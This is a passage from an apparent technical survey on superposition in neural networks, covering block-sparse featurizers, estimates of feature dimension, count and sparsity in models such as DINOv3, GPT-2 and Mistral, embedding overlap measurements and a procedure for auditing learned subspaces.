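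Training does not necessarily find such constructions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the task also contained a linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a similar network without the mixing. When trained on squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it used 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and handled all 100, but its outputs were about 19% too small.

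## Estimating the dimension, number and activity of features in a real model

The bounds depend on k, N, s and d, but we can read only d directly from a network. The running case has so far used a dictionary size for N and assumed values for s and k. We cannot measure k with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, because each dictionary element is a single direction. A block-sparse featurizer instead learns a small subspace for each element, so we can measure how many dimensions of that subspace the activations use.

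### How a Grassmannian featurizer works

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe three versions of the block-sparse featurizer and train them on vision models. In the Grassmannian version, the dictionary consists of N matrices U_1, …, U_N, each with d rows and k orthonormal columns. The experimenter chooses N, k and s before training, which then repeats these steps:

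1. Project the activation x onto every block and scale the result, so that z_i = γ U_i^T x. The factor γ is a single learned number that all blocks share. The encoder has no other weights of its own.
2. Keep the s blocks with the largest ‖z_i‖ and set the others to zero.
3. Reconstruct the activation as the sum of U_i z_i over the blocks that remain.
4. Adjust the blocks and γ to reduce the squared reconstruction error. An extra term trains the next s blocks in the ranking to reconstruct whatever the selected ones missed, which helps blocks that rarely rank high enough.
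5. Every 20 steps, make the columns of each block orthonormal again.

The selection depends only on the length of z_i, which is the same in any basis of the block, so the method learns subspaces without favouring any direction inside them. Apart from γ, the encoder is the projection readout from the earlier sections. The featurizer selects all s blocks at once, so interference is more likely to make it select a wrong block than in block orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects one block at a time and refits after each.

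The other two versions have separate encoder and decoder weights. The vanilla version still keeps the s largest blocks. The group lasso version subtracts a threshold from each block's length, so the number of active blocks can vary between inputs.

### A test with known features

Fel and colleagues tested the featurizers on artificial data with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half of the features were lines and half were shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, which span two or three dimensions. Each data point was the sum of four features. They matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then computed R², the share of the variance in the feature's contribution that this block reproduced. The three featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97. An ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 0.53, even though the test allowed it several directions per feature. A least-squares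 fit that was given the active subspaces scored 0.99.

These scores are about as high as projection allows. Three other active features of equal strength add about 3 × 3/128, or 7%, of a feature's energy to the readout of a three-dimensional block, so projection onto a perfectly learned block would give a score of about 0.93. For a line in a one-dimensional block, the score would be 0.98.

Jerpelea and Ananthram obtained a lower mean of 0.77 on similar data with 256 three-dimensional Grassmannian blocks. Fel and colleagues report each method at the best setting they tried, which may explain part of the difference. Across ten random seeds, a single block captured each feature at least once, but for some shapes this did not happen in every run. The method can find the right subspaces, but one run may not count them correctly. The dimensions of the features in this test also add up to only about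 1.9 times the dimension of the space, compared with 16 to 64 times in the running case.

### The dimension of features in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues trained featurizers on the 768-dimensional final-layer activations of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. They varied the block size from 1 to 32, the number of blocks from 4,096 to 32,768, and the number of active blocks from 8 to 64. Reconstruction improved whenever any of the three increased, so they could not use it to determine the right block size.

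They therefore compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. The total includes the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their coordinates, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Blocks save bits mainly in specifying which ones are active. With four-dimensional blocks, specifying 32 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 300 bits, while specifying the same 128 coordinates separately out of 32,768 takes about 1,200 bits. Larger blocks leave less error but require more coordinates.

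To set the required accuracy, Fel and colleagues degraded the activations and measured the effect on other tasks. Classification and segmentation hardly got worse until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance, but depth estimation got worse after a loss of only about 10%. At the 20% level, the Grassmannian description was shortest at a block size of 2 to 4, and it was shorter than a sparse autoencoder's for every number of blocks and every number of active blocks. For the vanilla version, the best block size was 1 to 3. The best block size also fell as the dictionary grew, so k and N cannot be estimated separately. Fel and colleagues warn that the minima are shallow, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any single value of k.

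A second measurement, the stable rank, estimates how many of a block's k dimensions the activations use. It is the total variance of the block's coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest axis, so it is 1 if the coordinates vary only along a line and k if they vary equally in all directions. The mean stable rank levelled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. Fel, Kowal and Byun add in a separate account of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that blocks of this size rarely exceed a stable rank of 4. Because the experiment excluded very large dictionaries and settings with more than 400 active coordinates, the results for 16-dimensional blocks come only from dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 blocks with 8 or 16 active.

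The value of 3 also depends on the measure. Fel and colleagues computed the effective rank too, which is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares and gives more weight to weak axes. The effective rank was about 10 for the Grassmannian and vanilla versions at a block size of 16. Both values can be correct for the same block. For example, if the strongest axis holds a third of the variance and the other 15 axes share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is 11.5. The group lasso version, whose penalty concentrates each block on a few directions, had an effective rank of about 2.7.

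Other models can give different values. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the vanilla version to a model that uses images, text and readings of a robot's own state to control the robot. With 16-dimensional blocks, the mean stable rank was about 5.3.

### The closest measurements in language models

There seem to be no measurements for language models comparable to those for DINOv3. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is a poor match for language. The closest results come from Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), who applied a similar method to the residual streams of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method also keeps the groups with the largest norms, and adds a penalty that pushes each group to use fewer dimensions. For Mistral,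 they used 4,096 groups of eight dimensions, with 10 active per token.

Some of these groups correspond to features the model uses. In prompts that repeat a sentence containing a month, removing the part of the activation that lies in Mistral's month group lowered the probability of predicting a month from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a weekday group barely changed that probability.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared several group sizes in GPT-2 while keeping the total number of active coordinates fixed, and the best size depended on the test. They measured absorption, which occurs when the units that normally represent a concept are inactive and other units represent it instead. With 30 active coordinates, groups of two dimensions had less absorption than groups of six for the first letter of a word (7.7% against 14.9%), but groups of six had less for families of concepts such as weekdays and countries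 (7.9% against 19.3%). These comparisons show which group sizes are useful, but they don't measure how many dimensions a typical feature has.

Even a direct measurement of group rank could be misleading. In artificial data with known features, groups that matched one-dimensional features had an average rank of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it. For eight-dimensional features, the averages were 8.1 and 7.9. The method therefore measured the eight-dimensional features well but greatly overstated the dimension of the one-dimensional ones.

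### How the cutoff changes k

The choice of cutoff matters even for a single, well-understood feature. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. Earlier studies found that each neuron, and each direction of a sparse autoencoder, covers a small range of angles, while Fel and colleagues found one Grassmannian block that covers all angles.

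They gave this block 16 dimensions, presented the network with curves at every orientation θ, and split the block's response into harmonics. The first harmonic repeats every 360 degrees, the second every 180 and the third every 120. Each harmonic occupies a plane, so k depends on how many harmonics we keep.

| Harmonics kept | Share of the variance | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 2 |
| 2 | 77% | 4 |
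| 3 | 89% | 6 |
| 4 | 96% | 8 |

Requiring half of the variance gives k = 2, requiring 85% gives k = 6, and the common cutoff of 90% gives k = 8. If each harmonic varies equally along the two axes of its plane, the stable rank is about 3.4, which matches none of these values. The feature has one degree of freedom, the angle, but its curve spans several planes.

The weaker harmonics are part of the signal. When Fel and colleagues replaced everything beyond the first harmonic with random noise of the same energy, the second and third harmonics each held about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18% and 12% in the real response. Some of InceptionV1's curve neurons respond in the same way to a curve and to its 180-degree rotation, which Fel and colleagues attribute to the second harmonic. If they are right, the network uses at least four of the dimensions. How later layers use a feature is a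 better guide to k than a variance cutoff, but measuring this requires an experiment for every feature.

### How splitting and merging change N

A dictionary can contain several elements for one feature, which makes N too large. A sparse autoencoder cannot avoid this if fewer directions are active than the feature has dimensions. Suppose a feature is a circle of radius 1, only one direction may be active at a time, and the error may not exceed 0.1. Every point on the circle must then be within 0.1 of the line along some direction, which takes 16 directions. A unit sphere in three dimensions takes at least 200. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version, in which the number of directions grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks.

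Real dictionaries show the same effect. In the Mistral autoencoder that supplies N = 65,536 for the running case, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 directions that respond to the names of months, compared with 8 groups from their own method. They also collected clusters of similar directions in this autoencoder and in one for GPT-2, and counted the dimensions needed to hold 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 1.67 times as many directions as dimensions in Mistral and 2.18 times in GPT-2.

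Blocks reduce splitting but do not eliminate it. Jerpelea and Ananthram found features divided between two blocks even when the dictionary had exactly as many blocks as there were features. The two blocks end up nearly orthogonal, each holding a complementary part of the feature, so a search for overlapping blocks would miss the split. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and report that most features were split among several blocks.

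The number of features found depends on the training method. For artificial data in which features tend to occur together, Jerpelea and Ananthram designed a selection rule that stops similar blocks from being active on the same input, which raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) instead uses labelled objects to guide training on DINOv3. For object categories without such guidance, its best single block detected 66.1% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59.2% for a simpler method that used the same labels. Even with guidance, one block often does not capture a whole concept.

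The opposite error, merging separate features into one, makes N too small and k too large. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three separate lines in one three-dimensional block. One of Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions, whereas Engels and colleagues counted the days, months and years in GPT-2 as three features.

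Some of these errors affect the estimate more than others. If a four-dimensional feature splits into two orthogonal planes that are always active together, N and s double while k halves. Nk and sk stay the same, and so does the typical interference relative to signal strength. Merging features that are active together also leaves these products roughly unchanged. But when 16 directions cover one circle, they add 16 to Nk, although the feature has only two dimensions.

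### How the sparsity setting changes s

In the Grassmannian and vanilla versions, the experimenter chooses s, so reading it off a trained featurizer only recovers that choice. Dalili and Mahdavi report that the sparse autoencoder for Mistral activates 285 directions per token on average, whereas their own method activates 10 groups with 80 coordinates in total. The autoencoder reconstructs 96.7% of the variance and the group method 98.6%. Good reconstruction is therefore compatible with values of s from 10 to 285, depending on whether we count groups or directions.

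The wrong setting also distorts the estimate of N. In the artificial data with four active features, raising the setting from 4 to 8 active blocks made every feature split. A setting that is too low can also split features. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the number of active directions from 64 to 32 in a test with four active features, an ordinary autoencoder went from using 32 to 647 directions per 16-dimensional feature, and it reconstructed those features much less accurately. Four-dimensional features still needed only about eight directions each.

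One way to choose s is to increase it until the reconstruction is accurate enough for the model's own task, as with the 20% error level for DINOv3. The resulting number is defensible, but it depends on the task, k and N. The interference formulas also assume that all active features are equally strong, so 285 active directions cause less interference than predicted if most of them are weak.

### When activations fill only part of the space

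The formulas also assume that features can spread over all d dimensions. If they occupy only part of the space, they overlap more, and the fusion frame potential shows how much more. Let λ_1, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of S = Σ_i P_i, and define

d_eff = (Σ_m λ_m)² / Σ_m λ_m²

This effective width equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal, which is the case for a tight fusion frame, and is smaller otherwise. Since the eigenvalues sum to Nk, tr(S²) equals (Nk)²/d_eff, and the last steps of the fusion frame derivation then give an average total overlap of

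k(Nk − d_eff) / (d_eff (N − 1))

This is the earlier lower bound with d_eff in place of d, and it gives the exact average instead of a bound. If the fusion frame assumptions hold and all features have the same average energy, the eigenvalues of S are proportional to the variances of the activations along their principal axes, so we can estimate d_eff from the activations without knowing the features.

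For layer 7 of GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi report that the 256 strongest axes hold 74.5% of the variance on ordinary text. The effective width can therefore be at most about 440 of the 768 dimensions, or 57%, which it would reach if the variance were spread evenly within these 256 axes and evenly within the other 512. The same share of Mistral's stream would be about 2,300 dimensions.

The measured dimension depends on the text sampled. On prompts about dates and times, 14 axes held 90% of the variance in the same layer, but this reflects the narrow subject of the prompts, not the capacity of the stream. Even on broad text, d_eff describes averages. Directions with little variance may still carry information, and a few very strong directions can make d_eff small even when the other features are spread widely.

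### The running case with low and high inputs

The low set of inputs uses k = 2, from the low end of the DINOv3 range, and the full width of 4,096. Its N = 4,096 groups and s = 10 active groups are the values Dalili and Mahdavi used for Mistral. The high set uses k = 6, from the curve feature, and keeps N = 65,536 and s = 50. This gives ks = 300 active dimensions, close to the 285 active directions of the Mistral autoencoder. The high set's width is 2,048, slightly below the value scaled from GPT-2. Neither set is an estimate of Mistral's true values, since most of the evidence comes from other models.

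The table assumes random subspaces and active features of length 1. The last column, calculated as in the previous section, shows how many features can be active while projection stays within 0.5 for every readout on 99% of inputs.

| Inputs | k | N | s | d | Typical error | Features that can be active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case, planes | 2 | 65,536 | 50 | 4,096 | 15.5% | 32 |
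| Only k changed | 6 | 65,536 | 50 | 4,096 | 26.8% | 24 |
| Only N changed | 2 | 4,096 | 50 | 4,096 | 15.5% | 39 |
| Only s changed | 2 | 65,536 | 10 | 4,096 | 6.6% | 32 |
| Only d changed | 2 | 65,536 | 50 | 2,048 | 21.9% | 16 |
| Low set | 2 | 4,096 | 10 | 4,096 | 6.6% | 39 |
| High set | 6 | 65,536 | 50 | 2,048 | 37.9% | 12 |
| Autoencoder directions as separate features | 1 | 65,536 | 285 | 4,096 | 26.3% | 37 |

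With the low set, the stream could handle about four times as many active features as it has, but with the high set it has about four times as many as it could handle. The last row exceeds its limit by a factor of nearly eight, although unequal strengths would make the real excess smaller.

The typical error is close to √(sk/d), and s contributes the most uncertainty to it because the evidence leaves the widest range for s. Miscounting the features in the dictionary has little effect on this error unless the same mistake also changes s or k.

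The number of features the stream can store is more sensitive to d. At a worst overlap of 0.1, the Gilbert–Varshamov argument guarantees only about 5,000 planes in 2,048 dimensions, compared with about 100 million in 4,096. Duplicating each coordinate of the Kerdock lines in 1,024 dimensions gives 525,312 planes in 2,048 dimensions, with a worst overlap of 1/32. At a worst overlap of 0.2, the Gilbert–Varshamov argument guarantees roughly 10¹¹ subspaces in 2,048 dimensions, even for k = 6.

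## Where trained networks depart from an even packing

The bounds treat all features as equally important and every overlap as equally harmful, but training a network to predict text enforces neither condition. The most systematic measurements cover single directions (k = 1) in language model embeddings and sparse autoencoder dictionaries. Both sets of directions overlap more than random ones would.

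### Overlap between token embeddings

A model's embedding matrix holds one vector of width d for each token in the vocabulary, and the residual stream starts from these vectors. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) computed the cosines between all pairs of embeddings in 45 open language models. Guha used the mean cosine plus two standard deviations to estimate how much overlap a model tolerates between unrelated directions, reasoning that most pairs above this value are related tokens, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

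This tolerance was above 0.2 in 14 models and below 0.1 in the other 31. Nearly all of the 14 use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score the next token. Guha excludes the 14 and argues that the other 31 pack their embeddings far better than random vectors could. Llama 2 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.0645. In Guha's simulations, only about 277 random vectors of that width could keep every cosine below that tolerance.

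These two numbers measure different things. The simulation limits the largest cosine of any pair, whereas some pairs exceed a threshold set two standard deviations above the mean. If the cosines are normally distributed, about 12 million pairs of Llama 2 tokens exceed 0.0645. The cosines of random vectors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the same threshold for them is 2/√d, however many vectors there are. On this measure, the embeddings of all 31 models overlap 1.4 to 4.5 times as much as random vectors.

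| Model | Width | Guha's tolerance | Same measure for random vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 4,096 | 0.070 | 0.031 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

Guha also observes that the tolerance tends to fall as width grows, and suggests that larger models may give up capacity for more reliable readouts. But random vectors show the same trend, because 2/√d also falls with width. Relative to random vectors, there is more overlap in the wider models. The tolerance is 1.4 to 1.7 times 2/√d in the four models with widths up to 2,560, and 2.0 to 4.5 times 2/√d in the models with widths of 7,168 or more.

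To estimate how many directions fit at a given tolerance, Guha optimised sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors in 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The optimiser started from random vectors and reduced the sum of the cosines raised to a power between 40 and 60, a sum that depends almost entirely on the largest ones. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss form, in which N grows as exp(dδ²/C), fitted the results badly, with an average error of 975%. Replacing ln N with ln(N/d) reduced the error to 7.9% and gave

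N ≤ d exp(dδ²/1.293)

The change makes sense because d directions can be orthogonal, with no overlap. A version with four fitted constants gives a capacity of about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B and 133 million for Mistral 7B Instruct.

The capacity formula describes only what the optimiser found, so it isn't an upper bound, although Guha calls it one. At δ = 1/64 and d = 4096, both versions allow fewer than 10,000 lines, whereas the Kerdock construction provides 8.4 million. The estimates for real models extrapolate from 32,000 vectors to many millions, where the two versions disagree widely. For Llama 2 7B, the one-constant formula gives 2.2 billion directions and the other gives 40 million. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable and that features are only hypothesised to tolerate the same overlap as embeddings.

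### Overlap in learned dictionaries

Dictionaries of sparse autoencoders are closer to what the bounds describe, since their directions are meant to be features. Borobia and colleagues measured how much interference the best linear readout of a dictionary must accept. Let u_i be the unit vector for feature i, and let S be the sum of all the matrices u_i u_i^T. A reading vector g that returns feature i at full strength has g·u_i = 1, and its squared interference from all the other features adds up to g^T S g − 1. The smallest possible value of this sum is 1/h_i − 1, where

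h_i = u_i^T S⁻¹ u_i

is the feature's leverage. The leverages always add up to d, so the sum of the terms 1/h_i is smallest when every leverage equals d/N. The dictionary then reaches the floor on average squared overlap. Otherwise its interference exceeds the floor by the factor

d (Σ_i 1/h_i − N) / (N(N − d))

Random directions have nearly equal leverages. In seven random dictionaries with 4.5 to 85 times as many directions as dimensions, this factor ranged from 1.0000 to 1.0005, so a value near 1 is not evidence that training has found an efficient arrangement. It also doesn't show that the features are readable, since the coinciding sets of orthogonal subspaces described earlier have a factor of exactly 1.

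The 40 trained matrices, which are 24 autoencoder dictionaries and 16 matrices through which MLP layers write to the stream, all had higher values, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. To test whether autoencoder training itself causes the excess, Borobia and colleagues compared two sets of dictionaries that EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had trained with the same recipe. One set came from ten layers of the language model SmolLM2-135M and the other from a copy of the model with random weights. The random copy's dictionaries had values between 1.0038 and 1.0065, and the trained model's were higher in all ten layers. Most of the excess therefore comes from what the model has learned, although the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

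The effect on typical interference is modest. The highest factor, 1.2018, is at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, whose dictionary has the same width and number of directions as the running case. With 50 random lines of equal strength active, it would raise the typical error from 10.6% to 11.6%. At that model's last layer the factor is only 1.0178. Dictionary size mattered much less than the layer. In Pythia-160m, the factor stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the dictionary grew from 5 to 85 times the width.

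### Correlated features can help one another

A cluster of overlapping features looks wasteful if all interference is noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that it can be useful when features occur together. In the toy network with one vector w_i per feature, the reading of feature i before the ReLU is

‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j + b_i

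where f_i is the feature's value and b_i is the bias. Suppose two features always have the same value and share one dimension, with w_1 = w_2 = 1/√2. The reading of the first is then f_1/2 + f_2/2, which equals f_1. Half of the correct answer comes from interference.

The same thing happens with many features if their correlations are strong enough. The N feature values of each input form a point in N-dimensional space. If all these points lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, a linear network can recover every value by projecting onto that subspace, as principal component analysis does. The vectors w_i are shorter than 1, so feature i contributes only ‖w_i‖² f_i to its own output, and the interference supplies exactly the missing (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i.

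The correlated arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its vectors add up to d, whereas they add up to about N in the usual scheme, where a ReLU removes the interference and each of the N features needs a vector of length close to 1. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the correlated arrangement.

Prieto and colleagues tested this with word statistics from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 frequent words occurred in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The network arranged the twelve months in order around a circle, because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98.

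The word "Beatles" shows most clearly how context helps. When only this word was active, the network reconstructed it with an R² near zero. In real passages its R² was above 0.5, and the reconstruction was better than for the word alone in 81% of the passages containing it. Words such as the band members' surnames improved the reconstruction, while the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives in passages that had similar words but not "Beatles".

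Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In a network of width 800, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the nonlinear decoder. The arrangement of features also depends on width. When twelve synthetic features had correlations that formed a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle at widths below 6, in pairs of opposite directions at widths from 6 to 10, and orthogonally at width 12.

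This kind of interference does not let the network store more independent information. The network can recover "Beatles" from its neighbours but cannot represent it reliably without them, and it can make errors on unusual passages. The data are also simpler than a language model's activations, and Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when each mechanism dominates.

The packing bounds still apply to unrelated features. Suppose the 65,536 planes of the running case form 8,192 groups of eight related planes. Taking one plane from each group gives 8,192 mutually unrelated planes. Their worst overlap must be at least 0.0191, compared with a lower bound of 0.0217 for all 65,536.

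Overlap within groups also only slightly reduces the overlap required between planes in different groups. The fusion frame bound requires a plane's overlaps with all the others to add up to at least 62 on average. If the seven other planes in its group each overlap with it by 1, half of the maximum, the planes outside the group must still contribute 55. The typical error from 49 unrelated active features then falls from 15.2% to 14.3%.

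### Related features that share a subspace

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to overlap. In incidental interference, unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they rarely occur together. In structural interference, features share a subspace because the model represents a relationship between them, such as the cyclic order of the days.

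Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors point in three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. The average squared cosine over the ten pairs is 0.175, slightly above the floor of 0.167, but the largest is 1, the worst possible value for a packing of five lines, because heads and tails lie on the same line. But if every input contains one hand and one coin result, the features that occur together are always orthogonal, so they do not interfere.

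The example can also be counted as having only two features, a hand feature with k = 2 and a coin feature with k = 1. Their subspaces are orthogonal, and the overlaps within each subspace are part of how the feature encodes its values. The reply to the spectral account is therefore the same as for correlated features. The bounds still limit the overlap between the shared subspaces of unrelated groups, but with different values of N and k.

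A set of measured directions does not come with labels that show which belong together. Ivanov and colleagues use the operator S, which does not depend on the order of the features. In the example, S has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the hand plane and 2 on the coin line, so its eigenspaces separate the two groups. They also prove when this works in general:

1. Define each feature's share of the dimensions as D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)². It is 2/3 for rock, paper and scissors and 1/2 for heads and tails, which adds up to 3.
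2. D_i is never larger than the feature's leverage w_i^T S⁻¹ w_i, and the leverages add up to d.
3. If the shares also add up to d, every D_i must equal its leverage. This happens only when w_i lies in a single eigenspace of S.
4. Features in different eigenspaces are then orthogonal, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame there.

In 3,200 training runs of the toy model, with 1,024 features and widths from 16 to 512, the shares added up to nearly d. The total was a little further from d when features were very sparse. Even in the sparsest setting, each feature was active on 1% of inputs, compared with an average of 0.08% in the running case. Ivanov and colleagues have not verified the condition in real language models.

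The toy features had no relationships to one another, so these experiments also do not show that related features share subspaces. Because the features formed groups anyway, a shared eigenspace is weak evidence that features are related unless something else supports it, such as how often they occur together or how later layers use them.

### Separate directions for writing and reading

The evidence so far comes from comparing the vectors a_i that write features into the stream. If later layers read the features with separate probes b_i, interference depends on b_i·a_j rather than a_i·a_j.

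In the construction by Garg and colleagues described earlier, any two writing vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, yet a linear readout works well because the component that all the writing vectors share doesn't affect the probes' outputs. The squared overlap of 0.81 is about 3,500 times the floor for lines in the running case, so someone who measured only the writing vectors would wrongly conclude that the features are unreadable.

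The 14 models with high tolerance typically have mean cosines between 0.1 and 0.9, which Guha takes as clear evidence that their embeddings are not in superposition. A component common to all embeddings would produce the same mean, and later layers could ignore it, so the embeddings could still be in superposition. Subtracting the average embedding before computing the cosines would help distinguish the two explanations.

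More generally, the angles between features can change without any change in what a network computes. An invertible matrix D can change writing vectors a_i to D a_i and probes b_i to (D⁻¹)^T b_i while every product b_i·a_j stays the same. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the hidden activations of small image classifiers by such a matrix and the weights of the next layer by its inverse, which left the predictions unchanged. The cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average in a network that classified handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in one for small colour photographs. In the digit network, about 28% of each activation's ten nearest neighbours also changed.

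A language model has less freedom to change coordinates than these classifiers. Its normalization layers divide by the length of the stream vector, and a general invertible matrix changes that length. Only rotations and reflections leave this step unaffected. Weight decay and noise also make some coordinates better than others. Overlap between writing vectors is therefore still informative, but mostly about how well projection would work.

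Measured interference can also look too small when probes return their own features at less than full strength. Borobia and colleagues give an example with three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, read by probes that return their own features at 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 of full strength. The largest interference is 1/20, a tenth of the 1/2 floor. Once each probe is rescaled to return its own feature at full strength, the largest interference is exactly 1/2.

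Training can produce probes with more interference than necessary. When Borobia and colleagues fixed random writing directions in a toy network and trained only the probes, average interference was about 1.9 times the lowest that those directions allow, but the training loss was less than a quarter of the loss with the probes that minimise interference. When they trained the directions and probes together, interference came within 3% of the lowest possible.

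### Unequal importance and frequency

If some features matter more than others, a network can reduce interference for those features by letting the rest interfere more. For example, it could give 1% of the 65,536 planes in the running case dimensions that no other plane uses. These 655 planes would take up 1,310 dimensions and have no interference. The other planes would share the remaining 2,786 dimensions, and their typical error would rise from 15.2% to 18.5% with about the same number active.

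Unequal frequency has a similar effect. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features. Even when all features were equally frequent, narrow networks gave only some of them vectors of appreciable length. Leaving a feature out adds a fixed amount of error, while including it adds interference, which decreases as the width grows. Above a width of order s ln(N/s), the network represented every feature. This expression is about 360 for the running case, so a stream of width 4,096 is far above the transition if all features are equally frequent.

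When the frequency of the i-th most common feature decreased as a power of i, the rarest features were the last to get a vector, and the network needed more width to represent all features. More frequent features received a larger share of the dimensions and less interference. Total loss fell because the frequent features account for most of it.

The fusion frame bound shows how much this can change the average. If each pair of planes counts in proportion to the product of the two features' frequencies p_i p_j, the lower bound on average overlap has the same form as before, with N replaced by

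N_eff = (Σ_i p_i)² / Σ_i p_i²

If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^0.2, an exponent that Guo and colleagues used, N_eff is 94% of N and the bound hardly changes. At 1/√i, N_eff is 34% of N and the bound for planes falls by 6%. At 1/i, which is roughly how word frequencies behave, N_eff is only about 83 and the bound gives no information, because a few very common features dominate the average and can have dimensions of their own. Rare features must still share the remaining dimensions.

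The training loss also affects which features a network keeps. In the toy networks of Borobia and colleagues, which had twice as many features as dimensions, training on squared error produced interference 19 to 32 times the floor. The vectors had very different lengths, so some features were barely readable. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises the largest errors most, brought interference within 0.1% of the floor. An even arrangement is therefore likely when the loss depends on the features with the largest errors, and less likely when it depends on the average error.

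### Curved features that fill part of their subspace

The bounds allow a feature to take any value in its subspace, but the days of the week occupy only seven points on a circle. This restriction does not reduce the average interference the feature causes, because points spread evenly around a circle have the same variance in every direction of the plane, just like values that fill the plane evenly.

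It does make the feature easier to read, because a decoder can pick the nearest valid point, and errors towards or away from the centre hardly matter. With 50 planes active in the running case, the error along the circle has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Each month's point is 0.26 from the boundary with a neighbouring month, and each day's point is 0.43 from the boundary with a neighbouring day. If the errors are normally distributed and the decoder knows the feature is active, it picks the wrong month on about 1.6% of inputs and the wrong day on about 0.006%.

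A curve can also span more dimensions than a later layer needs. The curve feature that Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1 has 59% of its variance in two dimensions and 96% in eight. In the running case, reading eight dimensions picks up four times as much interference energy as reading two. The signal would be about 10 times as strong as the interference if the layer reads eight dimensions and about 25 times as strong if it reads two, so reading two is better whenever the first harmonic is enough. The error depends on k, the number of dimensions the later layer reads.

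When a feature uses the directions of its subspace unequally, total overlap also gives the wrong weight to each direction. If C_j is the average of z_j z_j^T when feature j is active, its expected error energy in the readout of feature i is

tr(P_i U_j C_j U_j^T)

This equals the total overlap divided by k when the feature has length 1 and no preferred direction. It is much smaller when the two subspaces share only a direction that feature j hardly uses.

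Some curves and maps do not involve overlapping features at all. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the relative direction of pairs of US cities, using data with no correlations between cities. The network learned two directions for the coordinates, and linear probes on these directions predicted the locations of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only these directions lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. If we counted each of the 1,000 cities as a feature, many pairs would overlap almost completely. In effect, the network has one two-dimensional feature with 1,000 values.

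### Auditing a learned set of subspaces

The measurements of embeddings and dictionaries cover single directions, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for a full dictionary of subspaces from a language model. The following procedure would provide one, with example values for 65,536 planes in 4,096 dimensions.

1. Prepare the subspaces. Remove blocks that are never active, because they affect the leverages without affecting the model. For each remaining block, find the axes that carry the feature's values and take an orthonormal basis U_i.
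2. Compute all pairwise overlaps. For each of the 2.1 billion pairs, calculate U_i^T U_j, its sum of squared entries (total overlap) and its largest singular value (worst overlap). This takes about 35 trillion multiplications, which is feasible on one graphics processor. Storing a histogram and the few thousand closest pairs is enough.
3. Compare the average with the floor, which is 0.000946. Random planes average 0.000977, only 3% higher, so the average alone cannot show whether training has spaced the subspaces evenly.
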